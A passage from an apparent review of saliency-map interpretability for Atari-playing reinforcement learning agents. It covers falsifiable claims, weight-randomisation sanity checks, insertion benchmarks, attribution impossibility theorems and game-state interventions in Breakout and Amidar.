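Claiming that an agent has a concept requires more evidence, because having a concept means treating different-looking cases alike and telling similar-looking cases apart. Nikulin and colleagues offered two accounts of tunnelling in Breakout, one for each version of their attention module. In one version, attention moved to the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and they suggested that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. In the other, they speculated that the agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply hit wherever it had hit before. Both accounts predict much the same play while a hole is getting deeper. Testing the agent on a wall with a finished tunnel on one side and a shallow dent on the other could distinguish them, since the agent has a reason to prefer the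 tunnel only under the first account.

When a map is taken to show a strategy, the missing evidence is mostly how often the agent follows it. Greydanus and colleagues described a "sophisticated aiming strategy" in Space Invaders, in which the actor's map highlighted an alien, then the critic's map did too, and the agent shot it. Supporting this claim would require counting, over many episodes, how often the agent shoots a highlighted alien next, and comparing that with unhighlighted aliens in similar positions. If the alien above the ship is usually both the brightest on the map and the next to be hit, the highlight may reflect the alien's position and not how the agent picks a target.

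An agent's memory of earlier frames makes this inference even harder. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) recommends saliency as a helpful tool, but not on its own. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, likewise concludes that methods which score input features cannot explain a choice by its long-term consequences. For such explanations, he suggests methods such as reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the separate kinds of reward the agent expects.

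### Why the claims are hard to check

Atrey and colleagues describe three pitfalls, the first of which is subjectivity. Saliency methods have no definition or measure of "aiming", so the observer decides whether a pattern counts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent plays Enduro, where the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. With 13 cars to go, the highlight moved from the cars to the counter, and they wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". They also note that the agent receives no reward between reaching the target and the start of the next day. A network could produce the same highlight by using the counter to predict when its rewards would stop, without anything resembling celebration.

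Their Ms. Pac-Man claims are more troubling taken together. They use highlighted ghosts to explain why the agent keeps its distance in one frame and why it gives chase in another. In a third, they say it "detects all the ghosts" but has no way out. When the highlight falls on a tunnel exit with no moving object in it, they say the agent "predicts" where Ms. Pac-Man will come out. Any one of these readings could be right. But if a highlighted ghost can accompany flight, pursuit or capture, the explanation comes mostly from the behaviour, which the observer could see without a map.

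Atrey and colleagues call the second pitfall unfalsifiability, meaning that no possible observation would show the claim to be false. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' caption about the "misunderstood" diver in Seaquest. The caption fits an agent that shoots the diver, but it would also fit one that steered away, since one could say that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy and fled. The caption doesn't specify what an agent that understood divers correctly would do differently.

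The third pitfall is cognitive bias. People learn video games by sorting what they see into types of objects and working out how those objects affect one another. Atrey and colleagues suggest that researchers expect the agent to do the same, and so interpret each bright region as an object the agent has learned and the relations between bright regions as a behaviour such as aiming. But a network trained on pixels and reward need not divide the game up this way. Besides these mistakes by specialists, there are others that lay users make.

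The problem also occurs outside games. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use saliency as one of two case studies of how relying on intuition can create an illusion of progress. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of hypotheses to test.

### A claim that could turn out false

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for such hypotheses:

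{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

X is a set of things a person can identify in the image, R is what the network is supposed to have learned about them, and B is a pattern of action over many frames. They rewrite the Breakout claim so that X is the bricks, R is identifying a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. This replaces "aims" with behaviour that an observer can measure by recording where the ball goes.

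The caption about the diver can go into the same form:

{divers} are salient ⟹ agent has learned {to respond to divers as it responds to enemies} resulting in {firing when a diver is in its line of fire}

One could test this by placing the submarine in the same position facing a diver, an enemy or nothing, and recording how often the agent fires. Firing in 90 per cent of the trials with an enemy, 85 per cent with a diver and 20 per cent with nothing there would be consistent with the claim. If the rate with a diver were instead 25 per cent, the claim would be false, because the agent would be telling divers from enemies. Rates of 90, 85 and 88 per cent would also refute it, because the agent would be firing regardless of what was in front of it. I don't think the claim loses anything by leaving out the word "misunderstood".

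The arrow in the template means that the map suggested the hypothesis, but it is easy to misread as a logical implication. Bright bricks led someone to hypothesize that the agent has learned about tunnels, but they do not entail it. "Salient" also needs a definition, such as brighter than regions of similar size in most frames. Without one, a researcher can keep defending the claim by choosing which frames to show.

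It also helps to say how general the claim is. Atrey and colleagues assume that if the agent has learned R, the map should stay much the same when the scene changes but the concept does not. The mirrored wall in Breakout tested this, and the result counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels anywhere. But an agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on one side would also fail the test, so the result doesn't rule out that narrower claim. Atrey and colleagues also warn that an agent may divide up the game differently from a person. A failed test therefore refutes the claim as worded, but the region may still matter to the policy for another reason.

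### Whether practice has improved

Nobody appears to have repeated the claim-by-claim count. The closest work is a survey of 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), which shares its title with Saulières's later survey. They endorsed Atrey and colleagues' criticism but gave no new figures, saying that most claims in the saliency papers were either explanations thought up after seeing the map or prior explanations checked only against the map. They also warned against causal wording for methods that reveal only correlations. This warning applies only partly to blur maps, because the researcher does change the pixels. A blur map can therefore provide evidence that blurring the tunnel changes the logits, but not that the agent shoots there because it sees a tunnel.

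Three years later, Beylier and colleagues still saw little testing of such interpretations, and they knew of only two studies that had analysed saliency in these agents quantitatively and systematically. One tracked how relevance shifted between objects in Breakout during training, and the other compared agents' maps with where human players looked. Beylier and colleagues also cite the 7 per cent, but describe it as the share of "interpretability claims" that anyone had verified. The original figure covers 46 claims about saliency maps, all published by 2019, so it isn't evidence about 2025.

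Their own method of totalling saliency over whole objects is better practice because it makes the step from pixels to objects explicit. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. They also compare agents under controlled conditions and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. They concede that the totals alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature. Finding out whether the network has a concept such as "tunnel" would still require a test designed for that concept.

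Surveys have counted user studies more often than tests of claims. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed, and Bekkemoen found none in most of the 189 studies he reviewed. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share across explainable AI at 0.7 per cent, or 128 of 18,254 papers. That search looked for explicit mentions of human evaluation, which may partly explain why its figure is lower than the 24 per cent in Milani and colleagues' smaller, hand-picked sample. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) says that user surveys with objective questions are still few but growing in number. User studies test whether people understand an explanation, so a paper could include an excellent one and still make an untested claim about its agent.

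Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest asking participants in user studies which change to the game would make the agent choose a different action, then comparing their answers with what the policy does. This would also work as a check on researchers, since someone who claims to know from a map why an agent moved left should be able to answer that question before running the agent.

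Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, want to go further and score explanations by whether they lead to a working repair. They plan to break agents on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and give each one to a language-model coding agent along with an explanation method. The coding agent can form a hypothesis, use the method again to test it, change the code and retrain. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. The coding agent might find the fault just by reading the code, so the plan includes a comparison run without an explanation method. As of August 2026, the study had been designed but had no results.

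## Checking the map against the network

A carefully worded claim about an agent is still unsupported if the map behind it misrepresents the network. Researchers can't tell whether it does by looking at the map, so they have devised tests, most of which need no human judge. Some tests change the network and check whether the map changes too. Others alter parts of the image in order of their importance on the map and check how the network's output changes.

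### Replacing what the network learned

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights cannot be reporting anything learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Give the output layer random weights and compute the map again for the same input.
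3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. SSIM measures similarity in local patterns of brightness, and the correlation of HOGs measures similarity in the directions of edges.

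A method clearly passes if similarity drops to about zero once the output layer is random and stays there, and clearly fails if similarity stays high throughout. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows a clear pass for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank image to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues found a clear failure in guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change however much of the network they randomised, whereas ordinary gradient maps passed.

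The choice of measure can determine the result of a randomisation test. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a bird was still recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the input, so shapes in the image remain visible whatever the gradient is. Many saliency maps display only the size of the scores, so their users could mistake the map of a largely random network for that of a trained one.

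Some of the shapes in a saliency map come from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, whose units are either active or switched off. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. Reinforcement learning has no labels to shuffle, and the agent studies below use only the weight test.

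Passing the randomization test is a minimum requirement for a faithful map. Random noise generated from the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely at every step, but it would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on an image classifier, found low similarity between the maps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because it can only rule out maps that ignore the weights.

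### Maps that barely depend on the chosen action

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) ran the weight test on the argmax version of layer-wise relevance propagation, using DQN agents for Pac-Man and 1,000 consecutive game states. A DQN has three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine the patterns into Q-values. The maps depended on the learned weights, but they reflected the fully connected layers poorly. Huber and colleagues concluded that the maps do not discriminate between classes, which for an agent are its actions.

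Each action has its own set of weights in the output layer, and all the actions share the layers below. A map for "right" therefore starts from different output weights than a map for "left". If randomizing the output weights hardly changes the map, switching to another action's weights probably won't change it much either. Such a map may still show which parts of the screen the shared layers responded to, but it doesn't help explain why the agent went left rather than right. Huber and colleagues add that methods that do distinguish between classes (here, actions) often produce noisy maps or leave out some of the layers.

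In their benchmark two years later, Huber and colleagues extended the weight test to methods that alter the picture, which, as far as they knew, nobody had done before for any kind of model. They first checked their three similarity measures on pairs of randomly generated maps, and the average similarity was below 0.04 on each measure. They then tested five methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods do.

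The exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the output layer. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The original method sums the squared change over all the actions, and scoring only the chosen action instead made the maps depend much more on the output layer. Their explanation is that the original score registers any general disturbance of the outputs. The arithmetic supports this. If random output weights are independent with an average of zero, the expected squared change over all actions is proportional to the squared change in the layer below, so a patch that strongly disturbs that layer tends to stay bright whatever the output layer has learned.

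A method can do badly on the test for a harmless reason. For example, LIME, which hides random combinations of image regions, produced maps that stayed similar on the measure that compares edges, but not on the other two. LIME divides a given frame into the same regions every time, so all its maps of that frame have the same boundaries, even when the scores inside them are unrelated.

### Uncovering the picture step by step

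Insertion and deletion test a map's ranking of the pixels. Insertion starts from a fully hidden frame and uncovers the pixels from most to least important. If the ranking is good, the output rises quickly, and the area under the curve is large. Deletion starts from the real frame and hides the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output fall quickly and leaves a small area.

Suppose a Breakout frame has four regions, and the Q-value of the chosen action is 0 when all four are hidden. Uncovering the ball adds 6, the paddle 3, the bricks 1 and the score display 0, regardless of order.

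| Order of uncovering | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, paddle, bricks, score | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Score, bricks, paddle, ball | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.25 |

The area here is the average height of the curve, with its points joined by straight lines, divided by the final value of 10. Random orders average 0.5, and a map has to score better than this to show that its ranking carries information. Deleting regions in the order of the first row gives Q-values of 10, 4, 1, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.25, the best possible deletion score for this frame.

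### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues used insertion to compare occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. The test uncovered 84 pixel positions at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. They left out deletion because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps. The agents were DQNs that played Breakout and Space Invaders well and Pac-Man and Frostbite poorly.

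They ran it in four versions. The frame started either black or filled with random pixel values, and the output was either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage. They used the advantage to isolate the agent's preference among actions, and estimated it as the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. They divided each Q-value by its value on the real frame and left the advantage unscaled.

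Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by trying 4,918 combinations on ten varied Pac-Man states and scoring them by insertion. For each method, they kept the best setting that took no more than about three seconds per map. This time limit probably affected the ranking. SARFA's best setting scored 7.03 on their combined tuning measure but took 12 seconds, so they used one that scored 1.46.

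The table gives the average area over 1,000 states, where higher is better. "Random" is a map of random scores. The LIME column shows the best result in each row from three ways of dividing the picture into regions.

| Start, output and game | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value: Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
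| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Black, advantage: Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Random start, Q-value: Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
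| Breakout | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Random start, advantage: Pac-Man | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

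When the test starts from a black image, SARFA is best at ranking what matters to the advantage in every game except Breakout. Occlusion is best for the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite and close to the best in Space Invaders. These results are the clearest evidence that a map suited to explaining how the agent rates its situation may explain its choice poorly. SARFA, which does not try to explain Q-values, scores below the random map on them in Breakout.

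With a random start, most of the ranking disappears. The random map has the highest advantage scores in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The bottom row gives little basis for ranking the methods, because the averages differ by at most 0.23 while the scores of individual states have standard deviations of around 3 or 4.

The tuned versions of occlusion and SARFA both use black patches, so Huber and colleagues repeated the test with other fills. Grey patches raised occlusion's random-start Q-value score from 0.54 to 2.98 in Pac-Man and from 0.56 to 3.54 in Frostbite, but lowered its black-start scores in those games to 0.32 and 0.50, no better than the random map's. SARFA's results reversed similarly with blur, though its black-start advantage scores stayed above the random map's in all four games. RISE came closest to working in every version of the test, but it scored well below occlusion and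 SARFA in the versions that suited them.

These results come from one kind of agent, and each method's settings were tuned on the same measure used to rank the methods. We can't infer much from them about a map whose maker adjusted the patch size until the picture looked sensible. Huber and colleagues warn against doing that, because it can produce convincing maps that don't match what the agent computes.

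### Comparing the map with expert judgement

Puri and colleagues tested saliency methods on the same expert-marked chess puzzles that had guided the design of SARFA, measuring how well each method picked out the marked pieces. Unlike insertion, this test has an answer key and needs no blanked-out pictures. But as Huber and colleagues point out, it measures whether the maps match human reasoning, which may differ from the network's.

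A saliency map is supposed to describe the engine that solved the puzzle, but the experts' answer key describes only the puzzle. A rule that marked the king, the queen and any piece under attack might often agree with the experts without consulting a chess engine. If the engine's choice depended on a pawn that no expert mentioned, a faithful map would score lower for highlighting it.

Agreement with human annotations is most misleading when the policy has learned something wrong, which is when a map is most needed. For example, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that relied on hint pixels added to the game frames. Someone annotating those frames from knowledge of the game would mark the ball or the ghosts, so the map that exposed the shortcut would score badly.

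Planted features can also provide a better ground truth for testing saliency maps. For image classifiers, researchers add artificial features that a network has to use and check whether the maps highlight them. Huber and colleagues doubt that this would transfer to agents, because there is no dataset to modify and it isn't clear how a long-term policy should react to such a feature. The hint-pixel study avoided both problems by training networks to copy an expert's moves. A benchmark could do the same if it also checked that the trained networks used the hints.

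### Pictures the network never saw

A more basic weakness of insertion is that it tests the network on images that never occur in the game, such as a half-black Breakout screen. Training did not determine what the network should output for them. Two networks could give the same outputs on every real frame, and so play identically, but respond differently to half-black ones. They would then get different insertion curves and often different perturbation maps. A large change in output may mean that the hidden pixels mattered, or only that the network responds erratically to large black areas.

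In their benchmark, Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the real one. They noticed because scaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 turned the curves upside down in those cases.

The highest scores in the table are suspicious for the same reason. Every Q-value curve ends at 1 because the last frame is the complete one. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the scores of the random maps suggest, an average of 5.65 in Frostbite means that partly hidden frames often received several times the value of the complete frame. Insertion gives higher scores for higher values, so a ranking that happened to uncover the pixels producing the most inflated values would beat one that made the output rise steadily to its value for the complete frame.

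A map and a test that use the same fill can also share errors. If black patches disturb the network in some peculiar way, the effect will show up in a map made with black patches, and a test that starts from black will score the map higher for it. This probably explains part of the reversal when occlusion switched from black to grey, although the fills also test different things, since black nearly deletes an object and grey adds one. Using a different fill for the test than for the map guards against shared errors, but it can also give a low score to a map that was right about its own fill. A cleaner remedy is to change the game itself, so that the network receives a frame that could occur in play.

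### Tests that contradict each other

Insertion and deletion can disagree even without strange inputs. Suppose the output equals the larger of two cues, both at 1, and a third region has no effect. A map ranks one cue first, the useless region second and the other cue last. On insertion, the output reaches 1 at the first step, giving an area of 0.83, the best possible score. On deletion, the output stays at 1 until the last step, giving the same area, which is the worst possible score. A map scores well on insertion if its top-ranked regions are enough to produce the output, but it scores well on deletion only if they include every region that could produce it.

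In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared saliency methods on ten such measures, for networks that classify images and text or make predictions from tables. They note that the measures often conflict. Their results also conflict with the weight test, which plain gradient maps passed in 2018 and guided backpropagation failed. On eye scans classified by the network EfficientNet, guided backpropagation tied for third of 15 methods by average rank, while plain gradient maps came second to last. A 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, also remarks that the methods that fail the weight test do well on other measures.

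The ranking of methods can also change with the network. On the same eye scans, layer-wise relevance propagation had an average rank of 4.5 for EfficientNet and 12.0 for a transformer, so it is risky to choose a method for a game-playing agent based on results from image classifiers.

Guo and colleagues responded to the conflict by training a separate network to produce maps that score well. They first ran existing methods on many inputs and kept only the maps that met a threshold on all ten measures. They trained the network to imitate these maps, then to make the summed scores of any set of regions correlate with the effect of hiding that set, which is essentially what four of the ten measures test. The network had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, though existing methods tied with it on two.

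They also prove that a map with the best possible correlation would be best on all ten measures. But they have to assume that one map is best for every choice of regions to hide, and no such map exists in the two-cue example. Hiding one cue changes the output no more than hiding the useless region, so the two cues and the useless region should have equal scores. But hiding both cues changes the output more than hiding one cue and the useless region, so the cues should have higher scores.

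Training an explainer network to score well on a measure is legitimate if the measure captures faithfulness, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful. Randomising the weights of the network being explained would be an awkward alternative test. Once trained, the explainer produces maps without access to that network, so the maps would stay the same. Someone would have to retrain the explainer after each randomisation step and compare the resulting maps.

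### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some widely used methods have a mathematical limit that better measures cannot remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, have both properties.

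Suppose a network's only input is the distance to a ghost. The Q-value is 3 at the current distance of 5 and 1 at the baseline distance of 10, so completeness fixes the input's score at 3 − 1 = 2. Near a distance of 5, the Q-value could rise with distance, fall with it or stay flat, as long as it is 1 at a distance of 10. The score is 2 in all three cases, so it cannot show how the Q-value would change if the ghost moved slightly.

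Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a class of networks contains one with any given score and any given behaviour near the input. The first assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image or a set of training examples. The second is that the class is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

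The main theorem follows. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether the output depends on a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when it does, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it doesn't. Always answering yes gives 1 and 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5. For any decision rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

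where both figures are the worst case over all networks in the class. No such rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

To check whether this happens outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of simple curves and ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. For the curves, the sign of the score contradicts the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. In the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, which is harder than testing a whole object such as a ghost, and none of the networks was a game-playing agent.

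The theorems do not rule out every use of these methods. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, and most methods are correct for linear models. The theorems apply only to methods whose scores add up in a particular way, which excludes the blur method and SARFA, but that is no evidence in their favour. Users can also change a feature many times and record the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach and say it can outperform many complex methods once the user has defined the task.

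### Testing one question at a time

Huber and colleagues give similar advice based on their benchmark, but they are more hopeful about the maps and don't think their results show that saliency methods are unsuitable for agents. In their view, none of the methods they tested can identify in general which region was most relevant to a decision, but each can be used to answer a narrower question. For instance, SARFA with black patches is suited to finding which objects' presence in Pac-Man affected the choice of action, and occlusion with black patches to finding which objects' presence affected the agent's estimate of its situation. On this view, a map that does well on the test with a black start and badly on the test with a random start hasn't necessarily failed, because only one of the tests matches the question the map is used to answer.

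The reply is convincing as long as the user chooses the narrow question before seeing which test the map passes. Otherwise, choosing the fill and output becomes another way to defend a map the user already prefers. The reply also makes the map less important, because once the question is narrow enough to test, the user can often answer it by testing the network directly.

Suppose a map highlights a ghost while a Pac-Man agent turns left. To test whether the ghost's presence in the picture affects the turn, a researcher could collect 200 states in which the agent turns left with a ghost nearby, paint the ghost black and count how often the chosen action changes. The paint has to cover the ghost in all four stacked frames, or the network could still detect it in the earlier ones. Black patches of the same size placed elsewhere in the maze would show how often any disturbance changes the action.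 If removing the ghost changed the action in 120 states and the other patches changed it in 10, the ghost's pixels would clearly matter to the turn. If the counts were 120 and 110, the agent would be sensitive to black patches in general, even if the map highlighted the ghost brightly.

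## Testing the claim by changing the environment

Painting over a ghost tests whether its pixels affect the network. But the patch may also hide a pellet or a piece of wall, and the game still has a ghost there that can catch the agent on the next step. Moving the ghost inside the game avoids both problems, because the game draws a new frame with the ghost in its new place and the researcher can let play continue to see what the agent does.

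### Where the change is made

Atrey and colleagues explain the difference with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A drawing function, F, turns the game state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action. Many rounds of this produce the behaviour an observer sees.

Blurring or masking part of a frame changes the pixels directly. The pixels then no longer depend on the game state alone, and F, the function that renders the game state as pixels, might never produce the resulting frame. If researchers change the game state instead, F still renders the frame as usual, so the network receives a properly drawn image.

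A properly drawn frame can still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, a researcher can have F draw a score of 3,000 on the first move of a game, a combination that never occurred in training. The network's input also includes a stack of recent frames, so if the researcher moves an enemy but redraws only the latest frame, the enemy appears to jump across the screen.

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they alter:

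| Type of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the agent somewhere new |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the researcher intended. Most saliency methods make distortions, although masking a whole object can amount to one of the other types of intervention.

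The type depends on both the change and the concept. Mirroring only the bricks in Breakout preserves the concept "there is a tunnel in the wall" but not "the tunnel is above the paddle", so the same change is fat-handed for a claim about the second concept. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks preserves both concepts.

### Running the test

For their experiments, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the game state. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard algorithm for training an actor and a critic together, and they made gradient, blur and object-masking maps of the same altered states. Their method comes down to these steps:

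1. Watch several episodes with the maps overlaid, and write down a pattern as a claim that could turn out false.
2. Check in the recorded frames that the pattern is really there, since this alone can sink a claim.
3. Choose a change to the game state that keeps the concept but varies something else that could explain the pattern, such as location.
4. Make the change, let the game redraw the frame and compute the map again.
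5. Average the saliency inside a box around the object, and compare it with the original. The two should be similar if the network has learned the concept.

The test only compares one map with another, so it can't show by itself whether a map is faithful. If an object is no longer highlighted after the change, the network may have stopped responding to it, or the network may still respond to it and the map is wrong. The saliency values are the same in both cases, so the researcher also has to record the logits, the action or the reward. Atrey and colleagues reported reward in one of their three studies and only saliency in the other two.

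Repeated interventions work poorly on recurrent agents, because these agents carry a memory of the earlier interventions. Researchers who can't reprogram the game can sometimes edit the pixels by hand to get the frame the game would have drawn. Atrey and colleagues say editing by hand would have worked for their Breakout study, though it is more tedious.

### A tunnel in another part of the wall

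Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall and also slid the bricks sideways by various distances to test the claim that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right in these frames, so the tunnel's distance from the paddle might have explained the change. So they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the saliency pattern still did not carry over to the new position.

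They concluded that location had confounded the original observation. The map had lit up around the tunnel as it formed, but the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

The general claim about tunnels therefore fails, but this evidence doesn't show that the saliency map is wrong. Breakout is deterministic, so an agent that settles on one routine will keep opening the wall in the same place and may learn to respond to a gap only there. A faithful map of such an agent's network should highlight a gap there more than gaps elsewhere.

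To check the map itself, a researcher could fill in the tunnel with bricks in 200 original frames and 200 mirrored ones, and count how often the agent's action changes. If it changed in 60 of the original frames and 5 of the mirrored ones, the network would be responding to a tunnel on one side only, as the map indicated. If it changed in 60 frames of each kind, the dark tunnel in the mirrored map would be an error.

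### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies, much as in Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score as a guide to its route, since in a deterministic game each score goes with a particular point along a memorised path. They tested this by changing the score in four ways:

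- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

The results are averages over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for the object-masking maps, from −0.10 to −0.02 for the blur maps, and, in the three cases reported for the gradient maps, from 0.26 to 0.29.

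The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant. In the appendix, three are significant, with p-values below 0.001, and only the fixed score's is not, with a p-value of 0.20. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of that correlation may also be an artefact. When an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so an early death could shift both quantities.

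Of the three studies, the saliency map did best in this one. It highlighted the score, and the agent played differently when the researchers altered the score. An engineer who concluded from the map that the policy depended on the score would have been right, and could have trained a better agent by covering the score up.

Saliency measures how much the output responds to the pixels, whether or not the response is useful. The score can therefore stay salient after it stops helping the agent, so the map doesn't show that the score is useful. Similarly, a driver who obeys a false road sign is as sensitive to the sign as one who obeys a true one. Atrey and colleagues say that saliency underdetermines behaviour, and their data support this.

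The study also doesn't establish whether the agent used the score as a guide. This hypothesis predicts lower reward, but an agent that was merely confused by unfamiliar digits would lose reward too. A better test would be to show the agent the score it normally reaches 200 steps later. If it then made the turn it normally makes at that score, that would be good evidence that it had memorised a route.

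### Distance to an enemy in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer and farther away and measured their saliency again.

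If nearness makes an enemy brighter, the correlation between distance and saliency should be clearly negative. These are the figures for the five enemies:

| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
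| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. The paper gives a p-value of 0.35, which is impossible for a correlation that large over 1,000 frames.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are unrelated, and that the observers had noticed a pattern that wasn't there. This is fair for the object-masking maps, where only enemy 4 clearly behaved as expected in ordinary play, but too strong for the blur maps. Nearer enemies were brighter in all five blur-map cases, so the observers had seen a real pattern, although distance accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the variation.

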